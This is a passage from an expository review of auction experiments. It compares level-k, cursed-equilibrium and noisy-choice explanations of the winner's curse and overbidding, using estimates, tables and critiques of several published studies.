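Truthful L0 and random L1 both bid x in this auction, so truthful L1 makes the same bid as random L2. Truthful L2 expects rivals to bid 9.6 below their signals. If it ties with the highest rival, that rival's signal must be 9.6 above the tied bid, which can be good news about the object. The equation for the best bid has no simple solution, but with these numbers the bid is about x + 8.5, more than either type of L1 would bid. For a signal of 100, the equilibrium bid is 92, while truthful L0, L1 and L2 bid 100, 90.4 and 108.5 respectively. The second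 step of reasoning therefore moves the bid further from equilibrium.

In a first-price auction, an L1 bidder also has to shade its bid. Since no rival's signal can be more than 24 away from x, a random L1 bidder expects rivals' bids to be uniformly distributed between x − 24 and x + 24. The best bid against them is x − a/N, or x − 4, compared with about x − 12 in equilibrium. If all six bidders are L1, the winner loses 4.6 on average.

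Random L2 overcorrects for the bad news here too, but another effect cancels this. At the best bid, L2 expects the object to be worth x − 9.3 in a tie, 1.3 less than an equilibrium bidder expects. But L2 also thinks a slightly higher bid would add more to the chance of winning than an equilibrium bidder does. L2 therefore bids only 2.7 below the value it expects, while the equilibrium bidder bids 4 below, and both end up bidding x − 12.

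| Bidder with signal x (N = 6, a = 24) | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | x − 12 | x − 8 |
| Fully cursed equilibrium | x − 4 | x |
| Random L1 | x − 4 | x |
| Random L2 | x − 12 | x − 9.6 |
| Truthful L1 | x − 12 | x − 9.6 |
| Truthful L2 | x − 12 | about x + 8.5 |

L1's first-price bid rises with the number of bidders, from x − 6 with four to x − 3.4 with seven, while the equilibrium bid stays at about x − 12. Kagel and Levin's subjects also bid higher when they faced more rivals, which cost them money.

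In some common-value auctions, L1 overbids with a low signal and underbids with a high one. Avery and Kagel ran a second-price auction in which two bidders each got a signal between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the signals. An equilibrium bidder with signal x bids 2x, because a tie means that the other signal is also x. L1 infers nothing about the other signal from winning, so they add the average signal, 2.5, to their own. With a signal of 1.5, L1 bids 4 instead of 3, but with a signal of 3.5, L1 bids 6 instead of 7.

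An L2 bidder with signal x in this auction expects a rival with signal y to bid y + 2.5. If L2 wins, it gets an object worth x + y and pays y + 2.5, so its profit is x − 2.5 whatever the rival's signal is. L2 therefore always wants to win when x is above 2.5 and never wants to win when x is below 2.5. In Crawford and Iriberri's solution, it bids 6.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

### L1 and the fully cursed bidder

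In both common-value designs, a random L1 bidder makes the same second-price bid as a bidder in a fully cursed equilibrium, because neither learns anything about the item's value from winning. L1 also gets the distribution of rivals' bids wrong, but in a second-price auction this error does not change the best bid.

In a first-price auction, how much a bidder shades depends on the distribution, so the L1 and cursed bids can differ. They are almost the same in Kagel and Levin's design, so it cannot separate the two theories at this level. An auction with private values and a = 1/2 can separate them. A cursed bidder with value 0.9 then has nothing to infer from other bids and makes the equilibrium bid of 0.30, while an L1 bidder with the same value bids 0.45.

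The theories also differ in how they explain why people bid differently from one another. Cursed equilibrium has a continuous parameter, χ, and a half-cursed bidder in the second-price example bids x − 4. No level-k type bids that amount, so the level-k model has to treat it as an error. But as χ varies from 0 to 1, the cursed-equilibrium bid in that example stays between x − 8 and x, whereas random L2 bids less than x − 8 and truthful L2 bids more than x.

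### Who decides what L0 does?

The choice between random and truthful L0 can change the predictions completely. With private values and a = 1/2, an L1 bidder overbids by half if L0 is random but bids the equilibrium amount if L0 is truthful. With common values, an L1 bidder suffers from the winner's curse only if L0 is random. A researcher who chooses L0 after seeing the bids, or includes both versions, can explain a wide range of behaviour.

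Crawford and Iriberri also mention a third version of L0, which bids at random but never above its own value. This sounds more reasonable than an L0 that may bid 100 for an object worth 10, but the model's bids would no longer match equilibrium under uniform values. With two bidders, low bids from the rival become more likely, so an L1 bidder with value 0.9 bids about 0.31 instead of 0.45. The model would then predict substantial underbidding in auctions where people usually overbid.

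Crawford and Iriberri reject such refinements because they see L0 as only the starting point of a bidder's thinking, before the bidder considers how others respond to the auction. On this view, L0 should be as naive as possible, and strategic reasoning should begin at L1. Most earlier work on games also uses a random L0. Crawford and Iriberri include a truthful L0 as well because it seems implausible to rule it out for everyone, and they cite support from experiments on communication. They also report how their estimates change without the truthful types.

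They also defend the model by pointing to its success outside auctions, which limits the freedom to adjust it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games support this for random L0, because the 35 subjects whose guesses exactly matched L1, L2 or L3 matched the versions built on it. Burchardi and Penczynski looked at the reasoning more directly, by recording the messages that pairs of subjects exchanged about their choices in Nagel's game. More than half of the subjects started from some idea of L0, and for most of these it was random play. But the starting point varied from person to person, whereas in most models everyone shares the same one.

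Researchers have chosen L0 differently in other settings. When some options have eye-catching labels, L0 favours them, and when players can send messages, L0 tells the truth. Crawford and colleagues see one principle behind these choices, that L0 should capture a naive first guess about what others will do. The principle is sensible, but it does not determine a single L0 for auctions, because random and truthful bidding are both naive. Camerer and colleagues describe their uniform L0 as a "placeholder assumption".

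Crawford and Iriberri accept that the best L0 is an empirical question. That is reasonable, but a researcher who uses bids to choose L0 cannot use the same bids as an independent test of the model.

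## How well does level-k fit the bids of earlier experiments?

Crawford and Iriberri used bids from earlier experiments to estimate the share of bidders who reason at each level. They compared the fit of the level-k model with that of cursed equilibrium in common-value auctions and of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in a private-value auction.

### The subjects and their first five bids

Two of the four data sets use Kagel and Levin's common-value design. One has 51 subjects in first-price auctions and the other has 28 in second-price auctions. The third has 23 subjects in Avery and Kagel's second-price auction, where the object is worth the sum of two signals. The fourth comes from a private-value experiment by Palfrey and colleagues, which had a low-value and a high-value version. The article reports 40 subjects for this experiment, but Crawford and Iriberri's supplement lists estimates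 for 80, so there were probably 40 in each version.

Crawford and Iriberri used only the first five bids of inexperienced subjects, because level-k describes how people bid before they have learned from others' behaviour. Eyster and Rabin had earlier fitted cursed equilibrium to similar data, but they pooled all the rounds and relied mainly on experienced subjects.

Using each subject's first five bids is a compromise. The first bid alone would be the purest initial response, but it would not show how a person bids with different signals. In most of the common-value experiments, subjects saw everyone's bids and signals after each round, so they had four chances to learn before their fifth bid.

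### From bids to types

The statistical model assumes that each subject belongs to one of six types: random L0, random L1, random L2, truthful L1, truthful L2, or an equilibrium type. Apart from L0, each type usually makes its best bid but sometimes errs. If a type expects a profit of S(b) from a bid of b, it makes that bid with a probability proportional to

e^(λS(b)).

When λ is zero, all bids are equally likely. As λ grows, the bidder makes fewer mistakes, especially costly ones. The cost of a mistake depends on the bidder's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

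In the high-value version of the private-value auction, a random L1 bidder with a value of 12 expects to earn 3.00 from a bid of 6 and 2.96 from a bid of 5. An equilibrium bidder with the same value expects 6.00 from a bid of 6 and 6.42 from a bid of 5. If λ is 5, the L1 bidder bids 5 about 83% as often as 6, while the equilibrium bidder bids 6 only about 12% as often as 5. A bid of 6 is therefore evidence that a subject with this value is at L1.

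For each type, the likelihood of a subject's five bids is the product of their probabilities. The subject's overall likelihood is the average of these across types, weighted by each type's share of the population. The estimates are the shares and values of λ that make the bids of all the subjects most probable. The logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, measures the fit. It is negative, and an increase of 2.3 means the bids are ten times as probable under the model.

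Extra parameters can only improve the fit, so Crawford and Iriberri also report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts a penalty:

BIC = log-likelihood − (m/2) × log n,

where m is the number of parameters and n is the number of bids. (Many textbooks multiply this by −2, but here higher is better.)

They tried one λ for everyone, one for each type, and one for each subject, and based their main conclusions on the last version. In that version, estimating the model amounts to assigning each subject to the type that best fits their five bids, and a type's share is the proportion of subjects assigned to it.

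### The estimated shares

The table shows the percentage of subjects in each type when every subject has their own λ. Some types bid identically in a given auction and have the same beliefs about the cost of errors, so they have to count as a single type in the model.

| Type | Kagel–Levin design, first-price | Kagel–Levin design, second-price | Sum of signals, second-price | Private values, first-price |
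|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random L0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random L1 | 59 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Random L2 | 4 | 21 | 9 | 4 |
| Truthful L1 | 18 | same as random L2 | same as random L2 | 14 |
| Truthful L2 | same as equilibrium | 32 | 22 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 16 | 25 | 4 | 16 |

In three of the four experiments, about six in ten subjects are at random L1, and almost nobody is at L0. Most people therefore respond sensibly to some belief about their rivals, even if the belief is wrong. Crawford and Iriberri say these shares resemble those from other kinds of games, although random L1 is more common in auctions. They suggest that private information makes an auction harder to think through.

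The second-price auctions in the Kagel–Levin design are the exception, with 32% of subjects classified as truthful L2, the type that bids above its own signal. Crawford and Iriberri doubt that these subjects arrived at their bids by reasoning. They suspect that the subjects knew they would not have to pay their own bid and overlooked the risk of winning at a price above the object's value. Kagel and Levin had explained overbidding in second-price private-value auctions in a similar way. The level-k model assumes that bidders don't make this mistake, so it classifies people who misunderstood the auction as truthful L2.

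Removing the truthful types raises the share of random L1 to between 63% and 78% in the other three experiments. In the Kagel–Levin second-price auctions, it also raises the share of random L0 from zero to 18%. Crawford and Iriberri take this rise in L0 as a probable sign that the model is wrong for those auctions.

### The fit compared with other theories

The table shows how much better level-k fits than a competing model when each subject has their own λ. A negative number means that level-k fits worse. For the common-value auctions, the competing model has a random L0 and 11 cursed types, with χ running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the private-value auction, where cursed equilibrium coincides with ordinary equilibrium, the competing model is QRE.

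| Experiment | Competitor | Lead in log-likelihood | Lead in published BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel–Levin design, first-price | Cursed equilibrium | −22.3 | −13.9 |
| Kagel–Levin design, second-price | Cursed equilibrium | 32.7 | 40.2 |
| Sum of signals, second-price | Cursed equilibrium | 9.4 | 16.6 |
| Private values, first-price | QRE | 54.8 | 48.2 |

Cursed equilibrium fits the Kagel–Levin first-price auctions better than level-k does because some subjects bid between the equilibrium bid and the L1 bid, and only a partly cursed bidder would choose such a bid deliberately. The estimates still put 47% of subjects at χ = 1, where the bid is nearly the same as random L1's, and 20% at χ = 0. Under both theories, then, about half the subjects or more ignore what winning implies about the item's value.

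In the second-price auctions with the same design, cursed equilibrium cannot explain bids above the signal. It classifies five of the 28 subjects as bidding at random, and the supplement shows that the level-k model assigns all five to truthful L2. Part of level-k's advantage in fit therefore comes from a type that its own proponents don't take literally. Even without the truthful types, level-k still fits better by 10.4 in log-likelihood.

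### Too many error rates

The level-k model estimates a separate λ for each subject, so it has 55 parameters for only 255 bids in the Kagel–Levin first-price auctions. Among subjects not classified as L0, the estimates of λ range from about 0.2 to 534. For 18 subjects, the standard error is larger than the estimate. One of them has an estimated λ of 244 with a standard error of 1,656.

The BIC should guard against this, but the published penalties match its formula only with a base-10 logarithm. The standard BIC uses the natural logarithm, which makes the penalty 2.3 times as large. For these 55 parameters, the penalty should be 152 instead of 66.

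With the standard penalty, a simpler model with one λ for everyone or one for each type has the best BIC in all four experiments. If each theory uses the error structure that suits it best, level-k and cursed equilibrium nearly tie in the Kagel–Levin first-price auctions, with BICs of −1,761.8 and −1,761.6. Level-k keeps a lead of 23.6 in the second-price auctions with the same design, 5.9 in Avery and Kagel's auction and 29.3 in the private-value auction. The correction leaves the ranking of the theories mostly intact but greatly changes the estimated mix of types. The next table shows the percentage of subjects estimated to be random L1 types.

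| Experiment | One λ per subject | One λ per type | One λ for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel–Levin design, first-price | 59 | 35 | 49 |
| Kagel–Levin design, second-price | 21 | 10 | 62 |
| Sum of signals, second-price | 65 | 56 | 94 |
| Private values, first-price | 65 | 98 | 99 |

The shares are similar across the three experiments only in the first column. In the Kagel–Levin first-price auctions, moving to one λ per type raises the share of truthful L1 from 18% to 54%. Truthful L1, random L2 and truthful L2 all bid almost the same as the equilibrium type in that auction. The share of subjects whose intended bid avoids the winner's curse therefore rises from 37% to 65%, although the data are the same.

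Crawford and Iriberri attribute the unstable shares to the simpler error structures, which likelihood-ratio tests strongly reject. People surely differ in how carefully they bid, but those tests require plenty of data for each parameter, and here each subject's λ is estimated from five bids. The data and programs are public, so other researchers can try a compromise that Crawford and Iriberri mention, in which the subjects' values of λ come from a common distribution with only a few parameters.

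### What the private-value bids can show

In the private-value experiment, random L1 and L2 bid differently from the equilibrium type only at a value of 12. At every other value, only the errors people make distinguish them from the equilibrium type in the model.

Even the subjects' errors do little to distinguish L1 bidders from equilibrium bidders. An equilibrium rival is equally likely to bid any whole number from 0 to 5, so a bid b in that range wins with probability (b + 0.5)/6. In the low-value version, an L1 bidder thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any whole number from 0 to 11, which makes the probability (b + 0.5)/12. L1 therefore expects half the equilibrium bidder's profit from every bid up to 5. Halving all profits has the same effect as halving λ, so an L1 bidder with a λ of 8 distributes bids in this range in the same proportions as an equilibrium bidder with a λ of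 4. When each subject has their own λ, we cannot tell a subject's type from these proportions.

A bid of 6 or more is certain to beat an equilibrium rival, so a bidder who expects such a rival loses a full unit of profit by raising the bid from 6 to 7. An L1 bidder with a value of 11 thinks the same increase improves the chance of winning, so it reduces expected profit by only 0.21. The estimated 65% at random L1 must therefore come largely from subjects who bid 6 or more at high values. Those bids are evidence of overbidding, but something other than a belief in random rivals could explain them. Rasooly makes a related objection to using existing data, which come largely from auctions with uniformly distributed values.

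Risk aversion is an obvious alternative explanation, and Palfrey and colleagues included it in their preferred model. They estimated relative risk aversion at about 0.5 in both versions, according to the survey by Kagel and Levin (2008), in *Auctions*. With two bidders and evenly spread values, that implies bidding two thirds of one's value instead of half, or about 7 with a value of 11. A model with only risk-neutral types would tend to classify such a risk-averse bidder as L1, because an L1 bidder would expect a bid of 7 to reduce their profit by less than an equilibrium bidder would.

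Crawford and Iriberri deliberately left out risk aversion and joy of winning to see whether level-k could explain the bids without them. That is a reasonable question, but their results show only that level-k beats QRE with risk-neutral bidders, not that it beats the model Palfrey and colleagues actually proposed. Their model also explains why people overbid in the low-value version, where random L1's best bid never exceeds the equilibrium bid, so the level-k model must count most overbidding as error.

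The omission matters less for the common-value auctions. Inexperienced subjects often lose money on average in these auctions, and risk aversion does not explain why they would accept a losing gamble. Bids may also reflect both noise and mistaken beliefs. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* reports that adding level-k, cognitive-hierarchy or cursed beliefs to QRE brought its predictions closer to the observed bids in another common-value auction.

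### Fitting and predicting

Crawford and Iriberri estimated the share of each type separately in each experiment and measured the fit on the same bids. A harder test would use the shares from one experiment to predict bids in another. They expect models with one λ per type to be more useful for prediction than those with one per subject, but with one λ per type, the share of random L1 ranges from 10% to 98% across experiments. Anyone using these estimates to forecast bids in a new auction would have to decide which experiment it most resembled.

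In *Knowing me, imagining you*, Breitmoser (2016) used data from seven auction experiments, fitting models to some of them and predicting the bids in others. Breitmoser's own model, "type projection", had the best fit and the best predictions. In this model, bidders overestimate the chance that their rivals have the same value or signal as they do. With private values, this makes the competition look closer than it is, so people bid more. With common values, it makes them infer less from winning, much as cursedness does. The estimated strength of projection stayed at around 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, even as subjects gained experience.

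Breitmoser also attributes the earlier studies' very different conclusions to their different assumptions about what bidders believe about their rivals' strategies. Breitmoser estimated those beliefs instead and found that inexperienced bidders underestimated how rational others were, but not in the way level-k predicts. The large shares of random L1 may therefore reflect a real tendency to underrate rivals, even if few bidders believe their rivals bid at random.

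## Does the winner's curse come from wrong beliefs about other bidders?

Random L1 bidders and fully cursed bidders respond sensibly to the mistaken belief that a rival's bid is unrelated to the rival's signal. If such beliefs cause the winner's curse, people should stop overbidding once they know how their rival bids. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) tested this in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* with an auction they call the maximal game.

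### The maximal game

Two bidders in a second-price auction each receive a whole-number signal from 0 to 10. All the numbers are equally likely, and the signals are independent. The object is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders.

A bidder with a signal of 3 has no reason to bid below 3 or above 10. The object is worth at least 3 and the winner pays the rival's bid, so bidding less than 3 saves nothing and risks missing a profitable purchase. The object is never worth more than 10, so any extra wins from bidding more than 10 would be at a loss.

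Now suppose the rival has worked this out too and never bids below their own signal. If our bidder bids 5 instead of 3, the result changes only when the rival bids between 3 and 5. If the rival bids 4, their signal is at most 4, so the object is worth at most 4, which is also the price. Winning then cannot make a profit and may lose money. The same argument rules out every bid above one's signal, so after two rounds of elimination the only bid left is the signal itself. Bidding one's signal is also the only equilibrium in which both bidders use the same rule.

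A random L1 bidder learns nothing from winning and bids what the object is worth on average, given their own signal. With a signal of 3, the object is worth 3 if the rival's signal is 3 or lower, which has probability 4/11. Otherwise it is worth the rival's signal, which is between 4 and 10. The average is

(4 × 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10)/11 = 61/11,

or about 5.5. For any signal x, the L1 bid is

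(x² + x + 110)/22,

which rises from 5 at a signal of 0 to 10 at a signal of 10. A fully cursed bidder bids the same amount, and a partly cursed bidder bids somewhere between that and x.

Bidding above one's signal can be profitable only if the rival sometimes bids below theirs. Both theories therefore attribute overbidding to a belief that other people sometimes bid below their signals, which no sensible person would do, and an experimenter can remove that belief.

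### Bidding against oneself

Ivanov and colleagues had students at Ohio State University play the game in two parts, with no feedback until the end. In the first part, each student bid once with each of the 11 signals against other students. In the second part, they bid once with each signal again, but against a computer that drew a signal and repeated the bid the student had made with that signal in the first part. The students knew how the computer would bid.

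In the basic version, 62 students had to remember their earlier bids. In a second version, 46 students saw their own earlier bids on the screen during the second part. In a third version, 26 students could not bid below their signal in either part.

If a student follows the L1 rule in the first part, the computer never bids less than 5. A student who then has a signal of 3 and bids 5.5 again can win only when the computer's signal is 3 or lower, and pays at least 5 for an object worth 3. Any bid below 5 would avoid this loss. Repeating the L1 rule at all 11 signals costs the student about 3 units of experimental money ($1.50) compared with the best bids.

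If beliefs cause overbidding, people who overbid in the first part should lower their bids in the second. In the third version, overbidding should be rarer or smaller from the start, because no rival can make the low bids that would justify it.

Ivanov and colleagues counted people as overbidders if at least six of their 11 bids were more than 0.25 above their signal but no higher than 10.

| | Basic version | Own bids shown | No bids below signal |
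|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 46 | 26 |
| Overbidders in the first part | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Of these, still overbidders in the second part | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Of these, now mostly bid their signal or less | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 62 overbidders in the three versions, 38 remained overbidders in the second part and only 13 switched to bidding their signal or less. Those who kept overbidding did not appear to lower their bids. Fewer than a quarter of their bids were best responses to their own earlier behaviour, and they gave up between 5 and 7 units of expected profit on average. In the third version, overbids in the first part were almost the same size as in the other two.

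In the basic version, 19 of the 62 students also bid below their signal or above 10 most of the time in the first part. Bidding below the signal never does better than bidding the signal, and bidding above 10 never does better than bidding 10. Ivanov and colleagues therefore think belief-based theories can hardly explain these bids, although under some beliefs they would do no worse.

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that their results cast serious doubt on belief-based explanations, but they left open some ways to defend those explanations. People might follow a rule of thumb and bid the object's average value given their own signal, without thinking about the rival. Their bids would then look like L1 bids in every version. Level-k would still describe those bids, but it could not predict how people react to new information about their rivals. Cursed bidders might also fail to connect bids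 with signals, even when the bids they see are their own. Or cursed equilibrium might be a theory of people who know how others bid but infer too little from winning, although it is not formally defined that way.

### Two replies

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on “Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?”*, replied that Ivanov and colleagues had misused level-k theory. The theory is about games, in which players have to guess what others will do, but bidding against a known program is a single-person decision. They also objected to how Ivanov and colleagues classified bidders. According to *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* (Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), Costa-Gomes and Shimoji showed that under a broader definition of overbidders, the bidders in that group clearly overbid at only 4 of the 11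 signals in the second part.

The point about single-person decisions is formally correct, but it does little to support the belief-based explanation. A level-k bidder responds well to whatever they believe, which should be easier when the experimenter supplies the belief. The objection also does not apply to the first part of the third version, where students bid against one another and overbid by as much as before, though only 26 people played it. The criticism of the classification is more serious, because it suggests that overbidding was less persistent than the table's counts imply.

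Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey repeated the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), using the version that showed people their earlier bids. The new bids were much more moderate. Only 12 of 1,012 were above 10, whereas 27% of the Ohio students in the two comparable versions had bid 100 or more at least once, and some had bid the maximum of one million. But bids at Caltech did not fall in the second part either, as the median rose from 5.1 to 6.0.

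Their explanation is that people who choose with some noise will overbid more often than they underbid. If the rival bids their own signal, a bidder who overbids loses nothing, because the price is the rival's signal and the object is always worth at least that much, but a bidder who underbids can miss a profit.

The same argument explains why bids need not fall in the second part. Students who bid close to their signal in the first part now face a rival who does the same, so they can overbid without losing money. Those who bid almost at random in the first part will probably do so again.

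Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey combined correct, cursed or level-k beliefs with noisy choices, estimating how strongly each person's choices responded to expected profit. The table shows how well each model fits the first part, on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming random bids and 1 means a perfect match to how often people made each bid.

| Model | Caltech | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and correct beliefs | 0.54 | 0.56 |
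| Noise and cursed beliefs | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Noise and level-k beliefs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Wrong beliefs improve the fit significantly, but by no more than 0.05. They matter more if the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. Level-k beliefs then raise the fit at Caltech from 0.40 to 0.51, while cursed beliefs raise it only to 0.41. Some of the improvement from level-k beliefs may therefore come from letting people differ from one another, which individual noise also does. In the best-fitting model, only 17% of the Caltech students are at L1, compared with about six in ten in most of Crawford and Iriberri's estimates. For 31 of the 46 students, no model fitted significantly better than both of the others.

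The estimates from the first part also predicted bids in the second part fairly well, though they were somewhat too high for bidders with high signals. The model with noise and correct beliefs at least slightly outperformed one in which people respond almost perfectly to their own earlier bids for 36 of the 46 Caltech students and 93 of the 108 from Ohio.

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey agree that all the belief-based theories fail badly if people always choose the best response to their beliefs, but they dispute that this counts against the beliefs themselves. Their model shows that people who respond only weakly to profit can produce the observed bids, but it does not explain why they respond so weakly. When someone bids a million for an object worth at most 10, calling the bid "noise" does little to explain it. One possible reason for the weak response is that people have trouble working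 out what would follow from winning, and an experimenter can test this without any rival bidders.

### The curse without a rival

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of California at Santa Barbara in which each participant bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise, the participant paid nothing and received nothing.

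A bidder who offers 60 buys only cards numbered 60 or lower. These average 30 and pay 45 on average, so the bidder loses an average of 15 per purchase. The bid seems attractive because the average payoff across all cards is about 74. For any bid up to 99, the average loss per purchase is a quarter of the bid, so the best bid is 0.

The 388 participants in the bidding sessions each made 60 decisions and saw the result every time. With 100 different cards, their average bid was between 29 and 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. Even in the best case, only 40% of bids were zero. Some people may have bid more just to have something to do, so Charness and Levin also used cards numbered from 20 to 119, for which the best bid, 40, makes a profit. More than 80% of bids were above 40.

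A simpler task had only two kinds of card, half of them worth 0 and half worth 99. Any bid between these numbers is pointless, since it buys the same cards as a bid of 0 and costs more. Most people saw this, and more than 80% of their bids were 0, 99 or 100. Bidding 99 gives an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Even so, people bid 0 only between 30% and 59% of the time.

The belief-based theories do not explain this even if we treat the computer as a seller who accepts or refuses offers. A fully cursed bidder would value every purchase at the average of 74.25 and would never pay 99. A random L1 bidder would think the seller accepts offers at random, and would offer 0.

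Charness and Levin then asked 86 other people to choose between four lotteries with the same payoffs as four possible bids in the two-card task or in a version with cards worth 20 and 119. About 80% chose the lottery that matched the best bid. Few people seem to want the gamble of overbidding when they can see its payoffs. Bidders have to work out for themselves which cards a bid would buy, and many do not.

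The lottery comparison changes several things at once, since people chose only once and from four options, while the bidders bid many times and could enter any number. Ivanov and colleagues also object that Charness and Levin had no version with a human seller, so they could not tell whether wrong beliefs about other people would have made the curse worse. A task like this also differs from an auction, in which several bidders hold signals about the same object.

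### Learning whether one has won

Moser (2017), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, kept the auction the same and varied only whether people knew that their bid would win. In the experiment, 72 participants in Regensburg bid in second-price auctions for an object worth the sum of two signals. Each signal was a whole number either from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60.

As in Avery and Kagel's auction, the equilibrium bid is twice one's signal. A bidder who ignores what winning implies about the rival's signal instead adds the average signal, here 30, to their own. With a signal of 5, they bid 35 instead of 10. If the rival follows the same rule, they win only when the rival's signal is also low, and the object is then worth at most 15. With a signal of 55, they bid 85 instead of 110 and miss profitable wins against rivals with high signals. A good bidder therefore cannot rely on a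 general rule of bidding less.

After 15 auctions against another person, the participants faced the same signals and rival bids again. This time, 39 of them learned before bidding whether their first bid had been higher or lower than the rival's, while the other 33 learned nothing new. Moser argues that a cursed bidder has no reason to use this information, because they think the rival's bid has little or nothing to do with the rival's signal.

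The information helped people who had won with a low signal. They lowered their bids 79% of the time, and nearly three quarters of these reduced bids were at or below 20, the most the object can be worth when both signals are low. To measure the benefit, Moser counted a profitable win as 1, a loss-making win as −1 and anything else as 0. Compared with people who had no information, low-signal winners improved by 0.31 per auction and high-signal losers by 0.19.

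Raising their bids was usually a mistake for people who had lost with a low signal, but they did so 83% of the time, almost as often as people who had lost with a high signal. The results of those who had lost with a low signal fell by 0.07 compared with the group without information, and the results of those who had won with a high signal fell by 0.05. These two situations were more than twice as common as the ones in which the information helped, so it had no significant benefit overall.

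People could therefore use the fact that they had won when its meaning was fairly obvious, but often they just raised a losing bid. Many bids also seem to have been unstable from the start. Of the 33 people who received no information, 30 changed at least one bid when they faced the same decisions again. This fits Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey's models, in which choices are noisy.

Moser also describes two earlier experiments that suggest people have trouble reasoning about hypothetical events. Esponda and Vespa found that voters made fewer mistakes if they knew beforehand that their vote would decide the election. Levin, Peck and Ivanov compared two Dutch auctions with a common value. In one, the clock stopped for everybody at the first bid, so a bidder who stopped it knew they had won. In the other, the clock kept running silently until everyone had bid. People did better in the first, where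 it was easier to see that a bid mattered only if it won.

### Separating the two difficulties

Koch and Penczynski (2017), in *The Winner's Curse*, measured both problems in one experiment with 182 participants in Mannheim. They began with a first-price auction in which one of two bidders receives a signal 3 above the object's value and the other a signal 3 below it. A bidder with a signal of 125 therefore knows that the object is worth either 122 or 128. If both bidders bid the same distance from their signals, the one with the higher signal wins, so the object is always worth the lower of the two values the winner thought possible. Bids had to be within 8 of the signal, and in equilibrium both bidders bid 8 below their signals, except when signals are near the bottom of the range.

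In a second game, nobody received a signal. Both players knew that the object was worth either 122 or 128, and the rules specified what would happen:

- A player who bids at least 6 more than the other wins, and both values are equally likely.
- If the bids are less than 6 apart, chance decides who wins, and the object is worth 122.

The best responses in the second game are the same as in the auction, but players no longer have to infer anything from winning. Koch and Penczynski also had people play both games against a computer, so that they didn't have to guess what their rival would do. Participants knew that the computer always bid its own signal in the auction and the average of the two values in the second game. The best bid against it was 5.99 below one's own signal in the auction and 5.99 below that average in the second game.

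The table shows results for people who had not yet played any other version. A bid counts as sensible if it is 5 to 8 below the signal or average when bidding against a person, or 5 to 5.99 below it when bidding against the computer.

| | Average bid, relative to the signal or average value | People who bid sensibly | Winners who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction against a person | −1.8 | 12% | 61% |
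| Auction against the computer | −2.8 | 43% | about 40% |
| Second game against a person | −4.0 | 39% | 32% |
| Second game against the computer | −4.2 | 64% | 24% |

Bidders against a person had to reason from the event of winning and form a belief about a human rival. Removing either difficulty more than tripled the share of people who bid sensibly. Koch and Penczynski then put all bids on a scale where 0 is the best bid and 1 is the average of random bidding. The estimated distance from the best bid was 0.81 in the auction against a person and 0.29 in the second game against the computer, where people had neither difficulty. Having to reason from the event of winning added 0.18, having to form a belief about a human rival added 0.20, and the other 0.14 appeared only when people faced both.

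These figures include every game the participants played, even those they played after practice with another version. In the first half of the experiment alone, before anyone switched between the auction and the second game, the total is again 0.81, but the four parts are 0.24, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.03. The evidence that the two difficulties make each other worse therefore depends mostly on the second half.

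By these estimates, difficulty reasoning about what winning implies accounts for 22% to 30% of the gap between actual bids and the best bid, and difficulty forming beliefs accounts for 25% to 37%. Another 30% to 36% comes from other sources, such as carelessness or a poor grasp of the rules. These proportions could be quite different in auctions with more bidders and a wider range of signals.

The part of the overbidding due to beliefs is also not evidence for random L1 or cursed bidders, because both theories predict the equilibrium bid in this auction. A level-k model with a truthful L0 can fit the bids, but only if 72% of people are L0, meaning that they did not think about their rival.

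Many people may have no definite belief about their rivals until something prompts them to form one. In additional sessions, Koch and Penczynski had pairs of people bid as a team and explain their proposed bids to each other in writing. Only 15% mentioned what the other team might do. In the main experiment, 39% of people who had first played the auction against the computer bid sensibly when they moved on to a human rival, compared with 12% of those who began with a human rival.

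Experience did not remove the difficulty of working out what winning implies. In separate sessions, people played 30 rounds, and after each round they saw the other player's bid and any signal that player had. By the last round, 90% bid sensibly against a person in the second game, but only 60% did so in the auction. Against the computer, everyone bid sensibly in both games.

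## Where level-k and equilibrium clearly disagree, which predicts bids better?

When values are uniform, as in most private-value experiments, level-k and equilibrium bidders make the same bids in a first-price auction, so these experiments cannot distinguish the two theories. Other distributions would make the bids differ, but Rasooly doubted that all subjects would understand them, and changed the auction rules instead. Keeping the values uniform also has the advantage that the level-k model predicts the same bids whether L0 is random or truthful.

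In both of Rasooly's auctions, two bidders have whole-number values from 0 to 100 and bid whole numbers in the same range. If they tie, neither wins.

### An all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the object, but everyone pays their own bid. An L1 bidder thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any of the 101 numbers, so a bid of b wins with probability b/101, and

expected profit = v × b/101 − b.

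Each extra unit of bid raises the chance of winning by 1/101. That increase is worth less than 1 even to a bidder with a value of 100, and the extra unit costs 1 for certain. An L1 bidder therefore bids 0 at every value.

An L2 bidder expects the rival to bid 0, so a bid of 1 seems certain to win, and the L2 bidder bids 1 whenever their value is at least 2. An L3 bidder expects nearly every rival to bid 1, and bids 2 whenever their value is at least 3.

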